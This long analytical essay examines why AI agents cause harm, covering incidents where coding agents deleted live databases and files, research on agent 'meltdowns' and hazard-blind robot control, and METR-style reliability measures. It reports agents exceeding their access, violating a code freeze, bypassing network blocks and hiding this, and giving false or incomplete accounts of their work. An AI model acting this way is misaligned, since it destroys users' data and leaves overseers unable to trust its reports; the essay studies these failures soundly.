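IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that human error has moved from driving to coding, where it is latent and far harder to mitigate. A fault in the code can affect every car in the fleet, whereas a careless driver endangers only one stretch of road. But Waymo can also update all its cars at once, which is impossible with human drivers. Waymo had the chance to correct the faults in its code because no single incident was a catastrophe.

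### Capability and authority

More capable systems probably make fewer mistakes at any given task. A better grid agent would be more likely to look for the maintenance log. But people tend to give better agents more to do, as Anthropic's experienced users did when they stopped approving each action in advance. If an agent makes half as many errors per decision but makes twice as many decisions, the number of errors stays the same, and each may do more damage if the agent also controls larger equipment. Shah and colleagues themselves say that the potential harm from mistakes increases significantly as AI systems become more agentic.

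Greater capability is also of limited help when the agent lacks information. Shah and colleagues note that medical staff often pass on important facts by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital records may make a poor decision. They add that a system working on one small part of a problem may not know the goals and constraints of the whole, and that the system combining the results may not know how the others produced them. They compare this to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which senior managers did not take engineers' concerns seriously enough.

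Shah and colleagues do not seem to have revised their argument in print. The closest later work from Google DeepMind is the 2026 paper on delegation by Tomašev and colleagues, who are concerned about misunderstandings in chains of agents. This concern is similar to the Challenger comparison, and testing each agent on its own would be unlikely to reveal such misunderstandings.

### Which premises depend on evidence

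The reasoning about adversaries is mostly a matter of logic, once it is clear what access an agent has. Supporting the premise about capability requires figures on how often agents fail at long, consequential work and whether that rate is falling faster than their authority is growing.

The premise that existing practices will carry over depends heavily on whether errors are correlated, because engineers often protect a system by adding a second check. Gorbett and colleagues calculate that if one checker wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 5% of the time if they are correlated.

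The premise that dangerous settings are rare depends on people keeping agents out of them. Shah and colleagues suggest that AI "could simply be banned" from such settings, and note that the leaders of the US and China have affirmed the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that countries at war might hastily put AI agents into military command, logistics and intelligence, especially if moving first brings an advantage, though war might also make them more cautious. Tests of AI models cannot settle whether agents will be kept out of dangerous settings, because that depends on what governments and companies decide to hand over to them.

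## Recorded cases of agents destroying what they were meant to look after

Software companies already let agents work on live databases and file systems, and several agents have deleted them. In most recorded cases the agent was doing a routine task, such as removing duplicates or fixing a login problem. Whether each case was an honest mistake depends on what the agent was aware of at the time, and the published accounts cover that in much less detail than what it did.

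### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test version of the software that customers do not use. PocketOS's founder described what happened in a post (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

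The agent encountered a mismatched login credential and chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway one command, and nine seconds later the volume, which held the live database, was gone.

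Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The company's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted it at once. The agent's token also let it do far more than anyone had meant to permit, though the two sides disagree about why. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed but the set-up process made the broadest one the easiest to choose.

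The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Crane had to use a three-month-old copy. The next morning people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails. On April 27 Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

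Crane believes the agent broke explicit safety rules. The rule it later quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user requests them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, but a careful developer would have seen that the reason for the rule still applied. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If it believed this, its mistake was honest but negligent, because it could have checked what the volume was for. If it realised that the volume might also serve customers and deleted it anyway, it was reckless. Negligence is more likely, but this is uncertain because Crane's post includes none of the agent's reasoning from before the command.

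### Grigorev's course platform

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, an online community whose free courses have attracted more than 100,000 people. On February 26, 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a record of what it has built, called a state file, and Grigorev had left his on an old computer. His own post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describe how this led to the loss of the course platform:

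1. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and planned about a hundred new items where Grigorev expected five or six. He had turned off permission checks, so the agent was already building them while he was still taking in the number. He stopped it.
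3. He told the agent to delete only the new duplicates, to show him the list first and to leave the live system alone.
4. Meanwhile he copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, so that Terraform's record now described the live platform.
5. The agent proposed to finish the job with a single command that destroys everything in the state file, which it called cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run.

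The command removed the database, the network and the servers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, deleted the automatic backups along with the database. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. Grigorev upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS then found a copy that he could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

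Of the four main cases, this one has the best evidence of an honest mistake, because the agent gave its reason before it acted. It said Terraform should remove the duplicates because Terraform had created them, which would have been correct an hour earlier. The agent was careless, since it had itself unpacked the file that changed what the command would destroy, but it showed no sign of noticing the change.

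Grigorev had told this agent not to touch the live system, but few people would call what it did disobedience, because an agent that is wrong about which system is live can break such an instruction while trying to follow it. His approval didn't prevent the mistake because he had the same false belief. He blames himself, not Claude, though he said he would never have unpacked that file there and then run that command if he had been working by hand.

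### The 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, but several reports are based on it, including TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. The agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock option prices. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, it completed most of the work but went wrong while rebuilding a test environment.

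The test environment contained junctions, which look like folders in Windows but point to files stored somewhere else. Correctly deleting a junction removes only the pointer. The agent's cleanup treated the junctions as real folders, followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. A French account, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, attributes the error to a script the agent had written. The deletion also damaged the project's git repository, so the developer could not recover the files' history. Other Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

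This looks like an ordinary honest mistake. Clearing out the test environment was part of the job, and none of these reports mentions an instruction against it. The agent was careless, since a good programmer would have checked for junctions before deleting folders in bulk. But forgetting to check is probably not the gross lapse that the *Model Penal Code* requires for negligence. The evidence is weaker than for the other cases because it all traces back to one anonymous post, but this is the only one of the four losses with no reported recovery.

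### Replit

An older case, from July 2025, is harder to excuse. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change the live system. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version, but he recovered it anyway.

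Lemkin's instructions covered exactly what the agent did, unlike the git rule at PocketOS. If the freeze was still in the agent's context, the agent knew that its user considered any change too risky and made one anyway. That would be reckless, and under DeepMind's scheme the case would probably count as misalignment rather than a mistake.

Recklessness seems the better label, though the agent may have made a more innocent mistake. It wrote afterwards that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. One conjecture is that it believed the database was empty, thought resetting it would destroy nothing, and had lost track of the freeze during a long session.

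*Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an entry in the OECD's collection of AI incidents, adds that the agent fabricated data to cover up its error. Deliberate concealment would be strong evidence against an honest mistake, though an agent may also hide an error it made honestly. However, the entry may be unreliable, because an AI system wrote it and it describes the data loss as permanent even though Lemkin had recovered the data.

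### What a confession is worth

Much of what people believe about the PocketOS and Replit incidents comes from the agents' own apologies. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, and the Replit agent called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) concluded from the PocketOS apology that the agent knowingly broke its guidelines.

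Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, a blog post attacking Crane for shifting the blame, argues that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard. That claim is stronger than it needs to be, because a language model's explanation can be accurate. Some of what the PocketOS agent wrote is easy to confirm, such as that it deleted something without being asked. Its statements about what it had thought are harder to trust, because a model asked to explain itself writes a plausible answer to the conversation so far, which by then includes the command, the damage and a user who wants to know why. An apology that admits to everything also fits the sycophancy described in Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, which says AI agents can produce whatever will appease the user.

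The two apologies also appear unreliable. The Replit agent was wrong about the rollback, which Lemkin could check. He told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged what the agent told him. The PocketOS agent confessed to breaking a rule about git commands, though the rule did not strictly apply.

Even taken at face value, the PocketOS confession gives little support to PC Gamer's reading. The agent wrote that it had guessed, had not read Railway's documentation and had not understood what it was doing. A person who said this would mostly be admitting to negligence. Recklessness would require having recognised the danger at the time, which a statement written after the disaster cannot establish.

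Reasoning from before the action is better evidence, though Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents showed that this can also be misleading. A Cursor user's complaint, *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, includes an image of the agent's reasoning. The agent thought a build folder "may not have been fully cleared" and issued deletion commands that wiped the drive, including the software library it was about to use. An agent that foresaw this result would hardly have issued those commands, so the deletion is stronger evidence of an honest mistake than any apology could be.

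### The conditions the cases share

Most of these agents were wrong about what an object was. They had enough access to destroy it, and nothing made them stop and confirm first.

| Case | What the agent apparently took the object for | How it had access | What stood in the way | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Storage used only for testing | A token from an unrelated file | A written rule about git | Copies held by Railway |
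| Grigorev | Unwanted duplicates | Control of the whole cloud set-up | A person with the same false belief | A copy held by AWS |
| 48,000 files | Folders inside a test environment | The developer's own files | Nothing reported | No file history |
| Replit | Unclear, perhaps an empty database | A live database open to a development tool | An instruction to freeze changes | An earlier version of the database |

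The written rules and instructions relied on the agent to follow them, and none would have blocked a command. Crane wrote that such prompts are advisory and that the services an agent connects to have to enforce the limits. Instructions are especially weak against honest mistakes, because the agent does not realise that its action is one they forbid.

A single command at each company, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, appeared to delete the backups along with the data. Both founders had relied on backups that were tied to the original. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, had not known that deleting a database on AWS also deletes its automatic backups. Both companies recovered their data because their hosts had kept other copies that neither the customer nor the agent could reach. In the Replit case, the earlier version was available all along and seemed lost only because of the agent's false statement.

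Less thoroughly documented cases fit the same description. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error. Opus 5 is newer than the model PocketOS used, so newer models can still make such mistakes, though single cases cannot show whether they make fewer.

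Other losses came from mistakes in writing a command, not from confusion about the target. Gizmochina (2026) reported that a user asked OpenAI's Codex for a script to remove some cache folders. A misplaced backslash changed how Windows read the folder's path, and the script emptied the whole drive. The CyberSec Guru described a similar quoting error by an agent clearing a cache for the Mythic Society, whose project in Bengaluru makes 3D records of historical inscriptions. Another agent deleted a 700 GB home directory while testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributed the loss to a clash between variables.

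These slips are also honest mistakes, but the distinction matters for prevention. Better information about what a folder contained would have helped the agent that misidentified the home directory, but not an agent that had identified the right folder and then mistyped its name.

### Disputed causes and missing counts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with something at stake. Crane wanted to hold Cursor and Railway responsible, and wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab was defending Railway and promoting its other products for agents. Their accounts agree on the command and the token, so those facts are fairly secure. Crane later conceded, in remarks that PC Gamer quoted, that PocketOS had made a mistake by keeping a key to its live system on a company computer.

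News reports wrongly blamed an AI agent for a deletion at the Swedish broadcaster TV4. On October 14, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) passed on a report from the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose unnamed sources said that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*. Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4 had investigated and found that the cause was human error and no AI was involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to edit the season again, and the launch slipped into 2027. The case does not belong with the others, though it shows that people also delete important work by accident.

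Companies may also make the opposite error and play down an agent's part in a failure. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes a disagreement over outages at Amazon. The Financial Times reported that AWS had an outage in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Amazon called it a user error. After further outages in March 2026, an internal document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. Outsiders have no good way to settle this. An outage at a large cloud provider could affect far more people than what happened at PocketOS.

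Incident databases do not yet provide a usable count of deletions by agents, and a total of their entries would reflect press coverage as much as accidents. The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS as incident 1469, but its numbering covers AI incidents of many kinds. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, is AI-generated, like its entry on Replit, and leaves out the recovery.

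The error rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many times agents have had the chance to delete something important and left it alone. About 8,000 of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, which gives some sense of the scale. A dozen well-publicised disasters could therefore be consistent with a very low rate of error per action. They could also be a small fraction of the true number, because a developer who loses an afternoon's work has little reason to publicise it.

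The losses were also far below severe harm. The PocketOS deletion disrupted a number of small businesses for several days, and most of the others hurt one organisation or one person. DeepMind's researchers could fairly cite these cases in support of their argument. Railway's offsite copies, kept in case of hardware failures and natural disasters, also protected its customer against an AI agent. But the argument depends on people continuing to apply ordinary safety practices. Crane and Grigorev were experienced enough to know about separating test systems from live ones, yet both had let the separation lapse, Grigorev to save a few dollars a month. They could recover because somebody else had a copy of their data, but a utility cannot restore a burnt-out transformer from a copy.

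## Why capable agents take harmful actions: obstacles and run-to-run variation

The agents that deleted databases in 2025 and 2026 could write working software, yet they destroyed data that a cautious beginner would have left alone. Some lacked a fact that would have stopped them, or had the fact and did not use it. Others met an obstacle and improvised, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a mismatched credential. Language models' output is also partly random, so the same agent may handle a situation well in one run and badly in the next.

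### Missing context

In the hospital example from Shah and colleagues, an agent sees only the digital records and misses what staff tell each other. Suppose a nurse tells the next shift that a patient reacted badly to a painkiller, but nobody has added this to the records yet. An agent that orders medicines from the records will order the painkiller again, however carefully it reasons. A more capable agent could avoid this mistake if it knew that hospital records lag behind events and asked the nurse first.

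An agent that handles one part of a larger problem can lack context too. Suppose a planning agent at a utility tells a second agent to cut maintenance costs by 5%. The second agent postpones work on a rarely used line, unaware that the planner intends to send much more power through it next month. The planner then sees that costs have fallen and the line is still in service, but doesn't see that its maintenance is overdue. Both agents have done their part sensibly. Giving every agent the full history would help, but it would cost more to run and could make the relevant fact harder to notice.

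### Context that an agent has but does not use

Giving an agent the missing fact does not always prevent harm. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had twelve AI models control a robot arm in simulated household scenes. In 91 of the scenes, doing what the user asked would cause harm, so the only safe response was to refuse. In one of these, the user asked the model to close a microwave, but a cat sat in the path of the door. GPT-6 Astra said this was risky when the researchers asked, but when it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat and hit it anyway.

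Most of the models showed a similar gap. Ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky when asked, but only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70% of runs. Across all twelve models, 37.4% of runs ended in harm.

Chang and colleagues sorted the harmful runs by what the agents wrote about their actions:

- In 48.7%, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard.
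- In 26.2%, it mentioned them but showed no sign of seeing a danger.
- In 16.3%, it saw a danger and went ahead, often while trying to work around it.
- In 8.7%, it got the victim or the hazard wrong, for example by describing a lit stove as off.

The agents wrote these comments after choosing their actions, so they may have noticed hazards that they didn't mention. When the researchers added a reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings, harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4% of runs. The agents apparently had knowledge that they did not always apply while busy with a task.

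Agents that operate computers can have the same problem. *SEAM* (2026) tested them on tasks whose harm was visible only on the screen. Open-weight agents, built on models anyone can download, often carried out the harm, though less often when they reasoned first. Adding one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction, without changing the pages on the screen, reduced harmful actions to between 1.1% and 22.0% for every general-purpose model. Proprietary models caused harm much less often, but they also left much of the harmless work undone.

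These failures are hard to classify under DeepMind's scheme. A model that recognises a hazard when asked must have the relevant knowledge, so its failure could count as misalignment under the broad definition. Under the narrower one, an agent that never considered the cat made an honest mistake, though probably a negligent one. An agent that saw the danger and went ahead is closer to reckless, but not always. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 placed medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which suggests it was guarding against a collision and had not thought of poisoning.

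### Improvising around an obstacle

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file, and introduced one of seven ordinary, harmless faults to see how the agents would respond. Nobody was attacking the agents or trying to mislead them, and a careful assistant could have stopped and reported the problem.

The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in five agent systems, most often GPT-5. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with a fault, or about 65%, the agent did at least one thing they rated unsafe at medium or high severity. They call such a run an accidental meltdown. The behaviours included searching far beyond the task, contacting strangers, bypassing access restrictions, exposing private information and making false claims about the result. In 406 successful runs without a fault, they found only one behaviour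 of medium severity and none of high.

The rate depended heavily on the fault. The table leaves out a pilot study of 80 runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 53 of which included a meltdown.

| Fault | Share of runs with a meltdown |
|---|---|
| A website limits how often the agent may request a page | 91.7% |
| A file requires administrator rights | 89.4% |
| A file is missing | 80.6% |
| The system refuses permission to read a file | 80.0% |
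| A web address leads nowhere | 69.5% |
| A page loads without the requested details | 14.4% |
| A program needs software that does not exist | 10.6% |

Agents told the user about only half of the behaviours. They left out of the final report even 41% of those they carried out successfully. This weakens the strategy of watching for small failures and correcting them, because people cannot learn from failures they don't notice.

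More reasoning did not help in Jha and colleagues' tests of GPT-5. Meltdowns occurred at all four levels of reasoning effort, and some behaviours generally became more common at higher levels. Several behaviours were also more common in newer or larger OpenAI models, though there were too few runs to establish a general trend. In *SEAM*, by contrast, agents that reasoned first did less harm. The results may differ because reasoning helps an agent notice hazards, whereas an agent that is already stuck may use it to find more ways round the obstacle.

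Runs with a meltdown also took more steps, so an operator could limit the number of steps an agent takes. A limit of ten would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns, but would also have cut short about 11% of the successful runs that had no fault.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, similarly found that when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 got stuck, they tended to force their way to completion instead of pausing or asking for help. In a separate example, an agent noticed that a computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk.

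Jha and colleagues define unsafe behaviour broadly enough to include advising the user to loosen the permissions on a file, so the 65% figure is not the share of runs that were dangerous. AI models did most of the labelling, and when a second model checked a sample of 150 meltdowns, the two agreed on 82%. The results show that agents often respond to a small problem by creating a larger one, but because the researchers chose the faults, the results do not show how often agents meet such faults in ordinary work.

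### How many meltdowns are honest mistakes?

Jha and colleagues did not sort the meltdowns by what the agents knew. Some were clearly, in part, honest mistakes. In a trial run, an agent could not find a text file on a researcher's website, so it collected and read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help with making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and campus security eventually became involved. The agent had gone far beyond its task, but it could hardly have foreseen that result.

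Another agent looked for a dataset but got a web page of search code. It treated the page as a table of data, analysed it and reported meaningless findings as a success. This looks like an honest mistake, though a careless one, because the first line of the file showed it was a web page.

Other agents crossed a boundary they had seen. One stopped when it worked out that the network was blocking a particular website. A setting designed to keep it working until it reached its goal then prompted it to continue, and it found a way round the block. It saved the method for later sessions and left this out of its final report. The agent may not have expected any harm, but it knew about the block.

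Of about 1,100 GPT-5 behaviours of medium or high severity, roughly a quarter involved getting past an access restriction, trying to read a protected file or weakening the security of a connection. In most of these cases the agent probably had some sign that it was crossing a boundary. This share is a rough estimate, and the true one could be higher because other behaviours, such as disclosing private information, sometimes followed from the same act.

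An agent that sees a boundary and crosses it may still be honestly mistaken about what it was allowed to do. In one set-up, the system blocked the agent from reading a file but let it take administrator rights without a password. The user had asked for that file, so an agent could reasonably have believed that the user wanted it to use those rights.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* judges intent from an agent's written reasoning, a method that could help sort these cases. But many agents in a meltdown intend to get round a restriction without intending harm. They either don't think about the consequences or consider them acceptable, so anyone reading their reasoning would also have to check whether the agent recognised a risk.

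### Bias and variance

An agent that has all the information it needs and faces no obstacles may still act differently from one run to the next. Statisticians divide error into bias, which is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how widely results spread around their average. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance.

Suppose the right load for a power line is 100 megawatts, and three agents each set it four times.

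| Agent | Loads set (MW) | Average load | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Erratic | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Improved | 98, 104, 98, 104 | 101 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

The steady and erratic agents have the same total error, but a fixed correction would help only the steady one. An engineer could correct it by subtracting 10 megawatts every time.

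Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask how more capable systems will fail. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It would be low for a system that consistently pursued the wrong goal and high for one that failed in a different way each time.

The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions designed to reveal unsafe attitudes. Each task was generally run at least 30 times to see how much the results varied.

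The models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty could explain this if hard questions both need more reasoning and produce more scattered answers, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate.

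Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions their errors also became less incoherent, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed about the same or rose slightly, and that trend was noisy. In an artificial task, small models were trained to imitate a simple procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As these models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

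In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look "more like industrial accidents than coherent pursuit of ..." that the systems were not trained to pursue. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about systems that are trained on a badly chosen goal and pursue it coherently.

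### Objections to the forecast

Error-incoherence measures the share of an agent's error that comes from run-to-run variation, not the total amount of error. In the table, the improved agent makes a tenth of the steady agent's error, yet its incoherence is 90% and the steady agent's is zero. Incoherence can therefore rise while a system becomes much safer. It could also rise while a system becomes more dangerous, if people gave the system more authority.

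Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepted this point. He replied to a critic that he and his co-authors had revised the blog post to say explicitly that the measure is separate from how overall error changes with capability. He agreed that parts of the post had been sloppy and took the blame. The version of *The Hot Mess of AI* presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference uses the more specific term "error incoherence".

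*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of longer and shorter runs on the same question. A long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the correlation between longer runs and less consistent answers would still hold, but it would reflect the questions more than the models, so it would be weaker evidence that long reasoning makes a model less coherent.

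Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object to the measure itself because it contradicts intuition in some cases. For example, if bias depends on a model's most common answer, a model that is right nine times out of ten has no bias, so all its error counts as incoherent, while a model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. They also report that most conventional measures of consistency, applied to the same data, show the opposite trend.

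A coherent model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions that left little room for either, and asked each one 20 times. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took an average of only about 1.06 incompatible positions per question. They designed the test to detect only glaring contradictions and included no long tasks, so it does not show that agents are consistent at work. But it suggests that some of the variation in other studies comes from unclear instructions, which agents often receive.

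The findings may also not apply to much more capable systems. *The Hot Mess of AI* tested models from 2025 and compared sizes only up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its method needs a known right answer, which the paper acknowledges limits what it can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. A system that behaved well in tests and pursued another goal elsewhere would not reveal that goal through its test errors. Sohl-Dickstein defended the extrapolation in his reply, arguing that measured trends in error are a better guide to very capable systems than thought experiments. That may be true in general, but the trend with size was the least consistent of the paper's main results, and has much less support than the link between longer tasks and more varied failures.

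### Variance and honest mistakes

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment and variance with accidents, but honest mistakes can show up as either bias or variance. If a maintenance log lacks an entry, every copy of the grid agent may overload the same line in every run. That error is pure bias, even though the agents are pursuing the right goal. Variance also doesn't prove that a mistake was honest, since an agent that bypasses a safeguard in one run out of ten may be reckless in that run.

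The distinction matters for prevention because repetition reduces only variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over several runs, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs and bias stayed the same. A utility could have an agent plan a change to the grid several times and compare the plans. This could catch an occasional lapse, but not an error caused by a missing log entry, because every plan would rely on the same log. The utility would also have to compare the plans before the agent acted, because it could not redo the decision after the line had burned out.

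## How often agents fail, and what the measurements leave out

The best-known measurements of how often agents fail come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and estimates how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer.

### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which METR expects it to succeed four times out of five. Length is the time a skilled person takes, so a horizon measures difficulty rather than the agent's running time, which is usually several times shorter. The people METR hires have no background in the project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in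 two hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes.

That figure is very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and, though she works at METR, does not take the specific number literally. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

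The growth trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human task times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR has since added harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of skills that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

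An agent that succeeds at 50% of tasks of a given length may succeed every time at some and fail every time at others. GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which its estimated success rate is 50%, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 AI models. When a model attempted a task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If only task length affected the odds, and each run were independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

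An operator could therefore learn which jobs not to give an agent, if those jobs resemble ones it has already failed. Running the agent again on a failed job would often repeat the failure.

### From 50% to 99%

Few people would give dangerous work to an agent that fails half the time. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, but others have tried to extrapolate one from its data.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it is constant, an agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The chance of completing a task of length t is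 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon.

Ord suggested that long tasks are chains of smaller ones, that failing any of these fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success rates seemed to fall more slowly as tasks got longer. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

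If an agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task, its 99% horizon (the length of task it completes 99% of the time) is about 1/69 of its 50% horizon. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time could therefore complete tasks of about nine minutes 99% of the time.

Hamilton (2026) tested a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and doctors use to study how long machines and patients survive. The curve adds a shape parameter, k, so that the chance of success becomes 2^(−(t/h)^k). When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls during the task, so an agent that survives the early part becomes less likely to fail as it continues.

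Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his constant hazard rate was probably wrong. He puts k at about 0.6 for most agents, while Hamilton's text gives 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones. Both put k at about 0.37 for people.

A falling hazard rate improves the odds on very long tasks, but for a given 50% horizon, it also means that more of the failures happen on short tasks. If k is 0.6, the 99% horizon is (1/69)^(1/0.6), or about 1/1,160, of the 50% horizon. The agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of about half a minute.

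The table compares four curves for this agent. The last is a log-logistic curve, the type METR uses, set to have the same 50% and 80% horizons as the Weibull curve above it.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 25% |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 2.8 hours | 5 minutes | 27% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 35% |
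| Log-logistic | 1.5 hours | 69 seconds | 38% |

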